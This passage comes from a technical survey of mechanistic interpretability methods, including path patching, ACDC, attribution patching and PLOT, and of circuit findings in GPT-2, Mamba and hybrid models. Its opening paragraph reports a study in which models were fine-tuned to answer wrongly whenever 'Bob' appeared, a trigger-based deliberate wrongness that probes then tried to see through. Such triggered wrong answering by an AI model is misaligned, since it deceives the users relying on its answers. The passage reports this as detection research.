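In a final experiment, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer wrongly whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" instead, then checked whether the probes could find the right answer to hard questions that mentioned Bob. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best simple probe averaged 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in the transformer. Its score was close to chance in both models on two of the eleven tasks, both involving arithmetic. These tests are encouraging for anyone who needs a working tool, but Paulo and colleagues did not look for circuits.

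### A proposed bottleneck

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to use interpretability to improve Mamba. They concluded that layer 20 of Mamba-130M forces information through too few channels. Removing this layer changed the model's predictions far more than removing either neighbouring layer. They then multiplied 435 of the layer's 768 activation subspaces by 5 and another 155 by 2. Similar interventions in seven state space models raised scores on six benchmarks by an average of 8.27%.

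The evidence for a narrow bottleneck is weaker than this suggests. Mohan and colleagues' test for sensitivity to the state's update rate selected 668 of the 768 subspaces (87%), which is hardly a small group. Some results are also inconsistent. The text reports a 17.5% improvement for Mamba on an instruction-following benchmark, but the ablation results list an accuracy of 72.5% both with and without the intervention. A redesigned model did better on tests with long inputs, but it combined seven changes that they did not test separately.

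Even a reliable improvement would not show what the amplified activations represent. Multiplying an activation by 5 can show that its size affects the model's output, whereas an interchange intervention tests whether the activation carries a particular value.

### How far these models are from transformers

People designed all the architectures in these studies without automated search. Most have token positions, stacked layers and a residual stream, and several of the methods rely on these features. For example, to patch the connection from one layer to a later one, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso subtracted the first layer's output from the later layer's input and added the first layer's output from another run. This works because the residual stream is a sum, and it would not isolate the connection in a network that combined its layers' outputs in some other way.

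Mamba is mathematically close to attention. Some state space models are equivalent to a form of linear attention, which computes the weights between tokens without a softmax. This similarity allowed Endy and colleagues to write Mamba's computation as a table of influences between tokens. A recurrent network with a non-linear state update may not have such a table.

Many of the experiments did not intervene on the recurrent state. Sharma and colleagues patched the residual stream and the outputs of components within each layer, and the feature comparison used only the residual stream. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, earlier work on transformers did not address questions such as how recurrent states store information and how to trace causal effects from one state update to the next. The induction and name-completion studies intervened on the state, but each covered one behaviour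 in a model with fewer than 400 million parameters.

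## Finding a mechanism without attention heads as a guide

Researchers have studied induction and name completion in Mamba, but both tasks already had explanations in transformers, so they knew roughly what to look for. For a new behaviour in an unfamiliar architecture, they would have no such explanation and would need to work out which steps the network carries out, and where. In a transformer, attention heads help with both, because they provide a short list of places to test and each head's attention weights give a clue to what it does.

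### The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) explained how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". "Mary" is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. The model ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. A simple algorithm could solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

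Ordinary activation patching doesn't show whether a head affects the output directly or through another head. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which tests one connection at a time. To test the connection from head A to a later component B, they did the following:

1. They ran the model on a base and a source input and stored the activations. The source was the same sentence with three unrelated names.
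2. They computed the input that B would receive if A had its source activation and every other head kept its base activation.
3. They gave B this input, let everything after B run as usual, and measured the change in the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had a large direct effect in favour of the right name. These heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on that name, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check this, they calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

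They then searched for heads that affect where these "name movers" attend, and found four in layers 7 and 8. Those four attend mainly to the second "John", and patching them made the name movers attend more to "John" and less to "Mary". Further rounds led to the heads that detect the repetition. The final circuit has 26 heads of seven kinds:

| Kind of head | Attends from | Attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
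| Previous token | Token after the first "John" | First "John" | Copies information about the name one position forward |
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repetition |
| Induction | Second "John" | Token after the first "John" | Signals the same thing by another route |
| S-inhibition | Last token | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
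| Name mover | Last token | "Mary" | Copies the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | Last token | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Last token | Varies | Takes over when the name movers are disabled |

Attention patterns were useful at every step. For example, path patching identified four heads that supply information to the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues could divide them into two kinds because two attend to the first "John" and two to the token after it. Patching alone would have shown that all four matter, but not that the model detects the repetition in two ways. The patterns did not fully explain what the heads do, though. The second kind are induction heads, which normally help a model continue a repeated sequence, but further tests showed that here they mainly indicate the position of the first "John".

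Even with this help, the explanation is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all other heads with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. But they also found groups of heads whose removal had very different effects on the circuit and the full model. These effects differed by up to 87% of the original logit difference. They also left the MLPs out of the circuit. Disabling any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but disabling all of them made the model unable to do the task.

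The circuit did help Wang and colleagues predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating both names should cause more errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" increased how often the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%, while mentioning John a third time instead reduced it to 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

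### How large the search becomes

A researcher can test each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads separately with 144 patches. Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads is still manageable, but there are 2^144 subsets, or about 2 × 10^43, which is too many to test. Working backwards from the output avoids most of this search because each round tests at most 144 heads against one target. However, this method can miss heads that matter only in combination with others. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers only when they disabled all the name movers at once and the logit difference fell by just 5%.

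Dividing a model into smaller units gives more candidates to test. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. That number is finite, but the linear subspaces of a single activation form a continuum, so no list of separate tests could cover them all. For example, GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 numbers at each position. Specifying one direction in it takes 767 numbers, and specifying a subspace of k dimensions takes k(768 − k), which is 7,580 when k is 10.

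DAS can search this continuum, but researchers must first propose a variable and choose a site. They can list some parts of a recurrent state, such as Mamba's channels, but a channel may not have a single function, and it has no attention pattern to suggest one. Endy and colleagues partly filled this gap for Mamba by constructing a table of influences between tokens. Testing whole layers leaves fewer parts to test, but units that are too coarse can hide the mechanism.

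### Automating the search for connections

Researchers have found several ways to reduce the work this search takes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates the pruning that others had done by hand. The researcher chooses a behaviour, a metric and the units of the computational graph. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, then works backwards through these units from the output. For each connection into a unit, it substitutes the signal from a source input and measures how much the model's predictions change. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently. The remaining connections are the proposed circuit.

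One test of ACDC used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

ACDC's result can depend heavily on its settings. On two tiny transformers with known algorithms, it did badly when it replaced activations with those from other inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. For most natural behaviours, though, there are good reasons to avoid zeros. Conmy and colleagues could tell which setting worked because they knew the right circuits, but someone studying a new architecture would have no known circuit to compare against. ACDC also outputs only a set of connections, so people still have to work out what those connections compute.

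### Estimating patches with gradients

Testing every connection or component still takes one run per patch. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposes estimating the effects of all patches at once:

estimated effect = (a_source − a_base) · g

Here a_source and a_base are the activations in the two runs, and g is the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change to the base activation changes the metric. One backward pass computes g for every activation. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each one at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four runs, so it is roughly 30,000 times as fast.

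The formula assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the size of the change. Nanda found this reasonable for small activations, such as the output of one head, but poor for large ones, such as the whole residual stream at a position. An entire recurrent state may be more like the residual stream. Nanda recommends the method for generating hypotheses, which researchers should then check with real patches.

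This makes false negatives the more serious error, because researchers never check the components that the estimate leaves out. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes, saturation and cancellation. For saturation, suppose an attention weight is 0.998 because one token's score is 6 higher than the only alternative, and the patch lowers that score by 8. The weight falls to 0.12, but the estimate is about 0.98 because the softmax is almost flat at the starting point. For cancellation, suppose an activation's direct effect is 1 and its effect through later layers is −0.8, so the true total is 0.2. If the method estimates the second effect as −0.99, the estimated total is only 0.01.

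Kramár and colleagues address saturation by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after them. They address cancellation by repeating the estimate, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the results. They also patch random groups of seemingly unimportant components to estimate how large any missed effects could be.

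Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to a different place. With δ = a_source − a_base, they write it as

error = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where H contains the second derivatives of the metric, which describe how the gradient itself changes. Since H depends on the whole network after the patched component, the curvature of the component's own activation function is a poor guide. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature produced errors of more than 750%.

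Zhang and Wang divide the size of the first term by the size of the estimated effect to get a reliability score. In Pythia-410M, flagging components with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. In the name-completion task, attribution patching ranked one head of the GPT-2 small circuit 27th in importance, while real patching ranked it 7th. The score flagged this head, and adding the error term moved it up to 12th.

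The errors below are averages over the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. On name completion in GPT-2 small, one correction reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced it to 3%. In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that one correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%. The correction therefore usually gives a better estimate, but it doesn't replace real patches.

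### Matching variables to sites by their effects

Gradient estimates rank components by importance for a behaviour. To find where a network represents a particular variable, DAS normally has to learn a subspace at each site and compare the results. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, reduce this cost by first looking for sites whose effects resemble the variable's. Their method works in four steps:

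1. For each variable in the algorithm, swap its value between many base and source inputs and record how the output changes. The result, u_i for variable i, is its signature.
2. Do the same for each candidate site j in the network, which gives v_j.
3. Distribute each variable's weight over the sites so as to minimise the total cost Σ Π_ij ‖u_i − v_j‖², where Π_ij is the weight that links variable i to site j. This is a problem of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one distribution to another as cheaply as possible.
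4. Test the sites with the most weight by interchange interventions on new pairs.

Researchers can first match large sites, such as layers, and then repeat the matching within the best ones. They can also run DAS only at the sites that PLOT selects.

One test used a recurrent network called a gated recurrent unit (GRU), with a state of 16 numbers. It adds two four-bit binary numbers, reading one pair of digits at a time from right to left. The algorithm's intermediate variables are the digits carried from one column to the next. In the illustrated run, PLOT matched each of the three carries to the state after the correct step. Another test used Gemma 2 2B, a transformer with 26 layers, on multiple-choice questions.

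| Method | GRU: IIA | GRU: time | Gemma 2 2B: IIA | Gemma 2 2B: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS at every site | 0.99 | 55 seconds | 0.90 | 510 minutes |
| DAS at sites chosen by PLOT | 0.99 | 15 seconds | 0.88 | 25 minutes |
| PLOT alone, main directions of variation | 0.94 | 20 seconds | 0.86 | 68 minutes |
| PLOT alone, original coordinates | 0.79 | 20 seconds | 0.83 | 49 minutes |

The GRU result shows that the procedure can work on a recurrent state. But it was an easy case for localisation, since the network has only four steps and each carry has an obvious place. Chang and colleagues also supplied the algorithm for both networks. Testing a proposed algorithm takes less compute with PLOT, so researchers could try more of them, but PLOT doesn't generate them.

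### Which shortcuts need a transformer

Most of these methods could in principle run on other architectures, although researchers have tested them mainly on transformers.

| Method | What ties it to transformers | Models in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Path patching | It is simplest where components add their outputs to a residual stream | GPT-2 |
| ACDC | Nothing in the algorithm, but direct connections between distant layers depend on the residual stream | Transformers |
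| Attribution patching | Nothing | Transformers |
| Kramár and colleagues' fixes | One recalculates softmax attention, and the other removes a layer's contribution to the residual stream | Transformers |
| Zhang and Wang's correction | Nothing | Transformers |
| PLOT | Nothing | A small MLP, a GRU and a transformer |

Mamba has a residual stream, so only the attention fix is clearly unusable there. The gates in a recurrent network can also saturate, so the problem that fix solves would remain, and researchers would have to derive a similar fix for each new kind of gate. Zhang and Wang's correction avoids this, but it requires gradients of gradients, which fast kernels may not support.

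### When many explanations fit

A search that takes less compute is less useful if many different explanations pass the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to check this exhaustively. Its main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true.

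They started from the network, enumerating every subnetwork that computes XOR on its own and looking for logic gates that could describe each subnetwork's neurons. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

They then started from the algorithm, as DAS does. One candidate computes "A or B" and "not both", and combines them with "and". The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and combines them with "or". Both reached an IIA of 100%, in a total of 159 different placements in the network. Interchange interventions can rule out some equivalent algorithms, but evidently not all. One reason may be that even a few neurons carry enough information to supply several sets of intermediate variables, depending on which activations the researcher counts as True.

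The problem was worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 if they started from the network, and from 8 to 3,700 if they started from the algorithm. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement of an algorithm. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

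These numbers partly overstate the disagreement. A value that passes unchanged from one layer to the next is present in both, so two placements of the same variable could both be right. The tasks are also unusually simple. XOR has only four different inputs apart from noise, whereas a language model has to handle far more varied inputs, and that variety could rule out more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the networks did have fewer explanations, though the decline stopped at about four gates. The researchers argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show that it does.

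Another reply is that an explanation need not be unique to be useful, since several might be equally good for predicting and controlling the network's answers. This is reasonable if the researcher cares only about the tested behaviour. But explanations that agree on every test may make different predictions about untested cases, and people often want an explanation in order to predict those cases. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments.

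Researchers studying a transformer consider mainly explanations in terms of attention heads, whose abilities they partly understand. This could exclude the right explanation, but it leaves a manageable number of candidates. Researchers studying a new architecture would have no such tradition to narrow their search.

A circuit can also score well even though it combines several mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. The circuit they found for the mixture in Llama 3.1 8B preserved 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on the box questions. But a circuit found on addition alone scored −17% on the box questions, so the two tasks use largely different mechanisms.

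Even a single task may involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and tested whether the circuit for one version of a task worked on another. Across three transformers, both circuits worked on each other's version in only 43 of 136 pairs. For name completion, they did so in 3 of 21 pairs.

### When the score picks the worse circuit

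If several circuits fit, researchers usually choose by faithfulness, which is how well a circuit reproduces the full model's output. To measure this, they replace all signals from outside the circuit, typically with signals from another input, and compare the resulting output distribution with the full model's. Automated methods use such scores both during the search and at the end.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether the faithfulness score identifies the better of two circuits of equal size. They used four automated methods, including ACDC, to find circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts and its accuracy on another. For three of the tasks, accuracy meant matching the full model's answers. Depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness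 score was less accurate in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

The losses were mostly small. In these reversals, the higher-scoring circuit did worse by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the method, and one point is one prompt because the second set had 100 prompts. Some reversals are unsurprising, since one measure compares whole probability distributions and the other compares only the chosen answers. The second measure also replaces signals outside the circuit, so neither measure directly shows which circuit the intact model uses.

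Geng and colleagues' results are harder to dismiss. They made random changes to a published circuit for the year-completion task and compared the resulting circuits. When they calculated faithfulness by replacing signals from outside the circuit with zeros, the worse circuit scored higher in 53% of pairs, with an average loss of 26 points. Changing the faithfulness metric didn't solve the problem. In thousands of comparisons, the worse circuit scored higher on all three metrics they tried.

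They attribute the reversals to what they call context distortion. Replacing the outside signals changes the inputs to the components that remain, so a circuit may get a high score because it tolerates the replacements well. To test this, they selected 100 clear reversals and restored some of the original signals without changing the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that gave the better circuit the higher score, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations per case, so the result shows that context can cause a reversal but not how often it is the main cause.

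A researcher with two candidate circuits for name completion in GPT-2 small can use the heads' attention patterns, the copying test and comparisons with known kinds of head as evidence separate from the score. In an unfamiliar architecture, the score may be the only evidence. An automated search would then repeat the same kind of error at many steps, and no one would recognise the result as odd. The context problem could also be worse in a recurrent network, where a replaced signal can remain in the state and affect every later token.

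### Where hypotheses can come from

Researchers can rely less on the score if they decide in advance what a plausible mechanism should look like. Methods such as DAS require this anyway.

Theories of the task are one source of ideas about the mechanism. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that researchers have placed almost no limits on alignment maps, and that linguistics can provide limits that experiments could prove wrong. Its case studies concern the sounds of language and the structure of words.

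The English plural ending, for example, sounds like "s" in "cats" but like "z" in "dogs", because it takes on the voicing (whether the vocal cords vibrate) of the sound before it. If a model represents voicing as a single variable, swapping its value between "t" and "d" should have the same kind of effect as swapping it between "p" and "b", and the plural ending should change to match. A subspace that passes the test for only one pair of sounds probably doesn't represent voicing. The prediction follows from facts about English, so researchers could test it on any architecture that processes speech.

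But a network may not use the categories that linguists do. A failed test could mean that the theory doesn't describe the network, or that the search missed the right subspace. And many behaviours of interest, such as deception, have no theory as detailed as the one for English plurals.

Researchers can also get hypotheses from the network's behaviour. Rai and colleagues estimate how much each connection contributes to each example, group examples with similar patterns, and find a separate circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses and test whether each group's circuit works on the others. The method needs a graph with gradients but doesn't need attention patterns, so it could help with a new architecture. It would show which examples the network seems to process similarly, but a researcher would still have to work out why.

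A third source is a mechanism known from another architecture. The GPT-2 circuit suggests looking for a variable that records whether a name has occurred before. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's results are consistent with such a variable, because Mamba seems to mark repeated names before layer 39. Sharma and colleagues' conjecture about factual recall would similarly suggest where to look.

Other parts of the GPT-2 explanation are unlikely to transfer. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and the position has the larger effect. The position is useful because the name mover heads can attend to any earlier token, and so can avoid the one at that position. A purely recurrent model can access earlier tokens only through its state, so a token's position would be less useful to it.

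Researchers may increasingly ask AI systems to propose mechanisms, and these systems can recall the literature on transformers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer from GPT-5 that lists the main parts of the name-completion circuit, with some errors. For example, it says the S-inhibition heads suppress the wrong name's logit, when they redirect the name movers' attention. An AI system that proposes this circuit for GPT-2 may therefore be recalling it instead of discovering it. A new architecture would have no published answer to recall, and the system might suggest a transformer's mechanism where it doesn't apply.

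It would help to know in advance whether two networks share a mechanism. To test this, Sun and Toneva create variants of each network by altering components that play no part in the behaviour, so the variants should keep the original mechanism. If two networks share a mechanism, a variant of the first should resemble the second about as closely as it resembles the first. Sun and Toneva measure resemblance by how well a linear transformation converts one network's activations into the other's. The final score runs from 0, when the networks are easy to tell apart, to 1.

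The test was calibrated on transformers built to check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms they implement sort the list, and two count the numbers. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups.

Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share a circuit for name completion, while Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. Sun and Toneva's scores are consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This supports studying a small model first and applying the explanation to larger models of the same family. But GPT-2 and Pythia are both transformers and still differ on this simple task, so a mechanism found in a transformer is only a tentative hypothesis about a recurrent model.

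The test also requires knowing which components are irrelevant. For name completion, Sun and Toneva identified them from the published circuits. In a new architecture, researchers would have to find a circuit before they could use the test to check whether a familiar explanation applies.

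## How the choice of unit changes the answer

A search for a circuit starts from a list of units to test, such as layers, attention heads or token positions, and it can only distinguish steps that happen in different units. Two studies used ordinary activation patching to examine how networks look up information in their context, and in both the explanation changed with the choice of unit.

### Looking up a value in a list

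Arora and colleagues trained their small models on a lookup task called associative recall. Their lists had 32 key-value pairs, from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. In the short example "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the last token is the query and the answer is 3.

They made the base input by replacing the relevant key, here the first C, with another token, so the model could no longer tell which value belonged to C. They then restored the original activation at one token, at the point where the first of the model's two layers passes its results to the second. The token at which this brings back the answer indicates how far the computation has got:

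- If restoring the value (3) works, the first layer has already attached the key to its value, and the second layer uses this link to find the answer. This is induction as transformers do it.
- If restoring the query (the last C) works, the first layer has already retrieved the answer.
- If restoring the key (the first C) works, the second layer does the whole lookup.

The table gives the average probability of the right answer, in per cent, for the largest models.

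| Architecture | Original list | Corrupted key | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Two other architectures never learned the task. Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, behaves just like the transformer. Mamba instead seems to retrieve the answer in a single layer, without induction. Results from one-layer models appeared to confirm this. One-layer Mamba answered 96% of queries correctly, slightly more than two-layer Mamba, while the one-layer transformer failed.

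### Opening up the Mamba layer

Saying that a model retrieves the answer in a single layer doesn't explain how the layer does it. Arora and colleagues suspected that the short convolution was responsible, because Mamba and Based both have one. They trained Mamba models with narrower convolutions, and the models still learned the task when the convolution covered two tokens but failed when it covered only one.

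They then patched the convolution's output, which required reimplementing Mamba. Ten of their Mamba models had learned the task to a useful degree. In nine, restoring the first layer's convolution output brought back the answer at an unexpected place, the next key in the list (F in the example). In the tenth, the second layer's convolution moved the key to its value.

Mamba also works in two stages, both inside one layer. The convolution brings the key and its value together, and the state space module stores the pair and retrieves it when the query arrives. The layer's output already has the answer at the query position, so patching between layers cannot separate the two stages.

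Arora and colleagues concluded that Mamba does perform induction after all. This is partly a matter of definition, since their first test counted a mechanism as induction only if the key was stored at its value. But the location of the key information is an experimental result, and it agrees with the work on pretrained models. The Mamba studies of induction and name completion had also found information entering the recurrent state one token late, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could not explain the delay.

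Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, show mathematically why it helps to bring neighbouring tokens together. They simplify Mamba to a single linear layer with a convolution that covers two tokens. At each position τ, the state stores the token x_τ under the label of the token before it, x_(τ−1). For a query q, the layer then outputs

Σ x_τ (x_(τ−1) · q)

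If the token vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the product in brackets is 1 where the previous token equals the query and 0 everywhere else. Only the value, the token that followed the key, remains in the sum. Storing every pair separately would take a table with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary, but a trained model compresses this table. Koren and colleagues found the predicted structure in the weights of trained linear models and recovered the stored pairs by projecting the state back onto the vocabulary.

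That circuit combines each key with its value at the value token, because its convolution covers only two tokens and cannot carry a key as far as the next key. The convolution in the standard Mamba layer covers four tokens, so it can. The right position to patch therefore depends on the width of the convolution.

### Whether Mamba needs its convolution

Arora and colleagues went further and called short convolutions necessary for this task in Mamba. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) gives reason to doubt this. On a version of the task with several queries, Mamba's accuracy was close to zero at most learning rates and nearly perfect within a narrow range that a coarse search can miss. At a well-chosen learning rate, one-layer Mamba reached 99% with its convolution and 98% without it. Adding a convolution to a one-layer transformer raised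 its accuracy from 2% to 99%.

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, compared tiny recurrent models that had the same amount of memory and differed in one ingredient at a time. At a shared learning rate, adding the convolution raised recall of 32 pairs from 0.52 to 0.98 in a gated DeltaNet model and from 0.15 to 0.59 in a version of Mamba-2. When they tuned the learning rate separately, the DeltaNet model reached 0.87 without the convolution and 1.00 with it, but the Mamba-2 version still never exceeded 0.17 without it. The convolution is therefore not always necessary, but it often makes the task much easier to learn.

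This dispute is about what a model can learn without a convolution, so it doesn't affect what Arora and colleagues found by patching models that have one. Okpekpe and Orvieto report accuracies for their convolution-free Mamba, but we can't tell from these where the model stores the link between key and value.

Arora and colleagues found one case in which the mechanism moves. In ordinary associative recall, the value always comes right after the key, so a model can pair them by position alone. Natural language has no such fixed spacing. To complete "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", a model has to connect "chicken" with "John" whatever words stand between them. Arora and colleagues imitated this with strings generated from a random grammar, in which related symbols form a tree and can be several tokens apart. The model is given one symbol as a query and has to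 return its parent in the tree.

Mamba did best overall, and the architectures mostly kept the mechanisms they had used on lists. But Mamba could also learn this task without its convolution, and the largest model then gave the right answer an average probability of 93%. Restoring the value token between the two layers now recovered most of the performance, as it does in a transformer, so Mamba's lookup was no longer inside the first layer, where it had been on the list task.

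The mechanism a model used did not predict how well it would generalise. On questions whose answers had not appeared in training, the transformer's accuracy fell from 96% to 68%. Mamba's accuracy also fell, and Arora and colleagues found no general advantage for either mechanism.

### Blocks of layers in hybrid models

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that single layers were too fine a unit for hybrid models, whereas the first unit chosen for Mamba was too coarse. They studied Qwen3.5 models, which have one softmax-attention layer after every three recurrent layers, and Granite 4.0 models, which have four softmax-attention layers out of 40 and use a different type of recurrent layer. Each prompt contains a dictionary of eight entries, such as "mango=wood", and the model must give the value of one key.

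When only layers 0 to 18 of Qwen3.5-9B were kept, the model did no better than guessing among the eight values. Adding layer 19, a softmax layer, raised its score to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is the full model. This layer is called the reader because it looks up the entry in the dictionary.

Since the score changed mainly at softmax layers, they treated each run of recurrent layers between two softmax layers as one block. They then intervened on a block's recurrent components in two ways, leaving the MLPs alone. Removal sets these components' outputs to zero at every token. A transplant replaces their activations at the last token with those from a source prompt that has the same dictionary but asks about a different key. The transplant succeeds if the model gives the source prompt's answer.

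The table compares these interventions on the block just before the reader with the same interventions on its individual layers.

| Model | Transplant success, whole block | Transplant success, best single layer | Accuracy after removing the block | Accuracy after removing the most damaging layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
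| Granite 4.0 1B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.73 |

In the Qwen models, transplanting any single layer left the answer unchanged, probably because the block's other layers still had the original question in their recurrent states and their outputs outweighed the replacement. In the Granite model, transplanting layer 23 alone produced most of the effect, so a layer-by-layer search would have succeeded there.

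### The Encode and Address roles

Only two of the eight blocks in Qwen3.5-9B had large effects. Removing the first, which Zeng and colleagues call the Encode block, reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.01, but transplanting its output at the last token never changed the answer. They also changed a value in the dictionary, say from "red" to "yellow", and restored the block's output for the original word. The model then answered with the original word in 98% of cases. Restoring the original word's input vector had the same effect every time, so the block seems to pass on which token it received without computing much that this task needs.

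The Encode block does much more than the dictionary task reveals. In a further test, the model still answered every question correctly after the block was replaced with a linear function that treats each token separately. But its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 10.6 to 44.7.

The other is the block just before the reader, layers 16 to 18, which Zeng and colleagues call the Address block. It determines which entry the reader looks up. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token. Zeng and colleagues measured the reader's preference for the right entry as the difference between its log attention on that entry and on the others. This preference fell from 5.45 to 1.36 when they left the Address block out of the computation of the reader's query only, but was still 4.80 when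 they left it out of the computation of the keys only.

They also traced where the block gets its target. When they copied the recurrent states of its three layers just before the last token, the model gave the source prompt's answer in 99% of cases. Copying the block's input at the last token had no effect. The block already had the queried key in its memory.

### Why removal and transplant disagree

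Removing the Address block from Qwen3.5-9B left accuracy at 1.00, but transplanting its output redirected 99% of answers. A researcher who only removed the block might have dismissed it, even though it determines what the model looks up.

A made-up example shows how redundancy can produce both results. Suppose the Address block adds 3 points to the right key's lead and later blocks add 1, so the intact model favours that key by 4. Removing the Address block cuts the lead to 1, but the answer is still right. A transplant turns the 3 points against the right key, and the later blocks offset only 1 of them, so the other key wins by 2.

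Removing the Address block lowered the reader's attention to the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06 and roughly halved the model's preference for the right answer, from 23.8 to 11.6 logits. Two later softmax layers still found the entry. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the recurrent blocks after the Address block, which carry a weaker signal of the same key. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, this weaker signal was not enough, and removing the block reduced accuracy to 0.13.

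The backup heads in GPT-2 small cause the same problem, which also occurs in other transformers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one layer of attention heads is disabled, a later layer appears to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect and noisy compensation of this kind in the later layers of several models.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place removal and transplant on a single scale. Let a_b and a_s be a unit's activations on the base and source inputs. They set the unit to

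(a_b + a_s)/2 + λ(a_b − a_s)/2

At λ = 1 the activation is unchanged, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes the two inputs, and at λ = −1 it equals the source activation. Setting an activation to zero or to an average corresponds to an uncontrolled value of λ that differs from prompt to prompt.

Ahmad and colleagues tested four language models on true and false statements. They varied λ for the one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict and measured how 81 later units responded. The contributions of 68 units to the answer changed roughly in proportion to λ, and 52 of those 68 opposed the neurons' signal. Most of those units already opposed the right answer in the unmodified model. Weakening the signal also weakened their opposition, which can look like repair even without a mechanism that detects damage.

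The backup in Qwen3.5-9B differs in that the later blocks support the right answer instead of opposing it, but it also seems to be present before anyone intervenes.

### Moving a block into another model family

Zeng and colleagues also asked whether the Address block does the same job in both families. They fitted linear maps between the two models' activations without changing either model's weights. In one experiment, they transplanted the output of one model's Address block into the other model. In another, they replaced the receiving model's whole block, including its MLPs, with the other model's block, which then processed the prompt itself.

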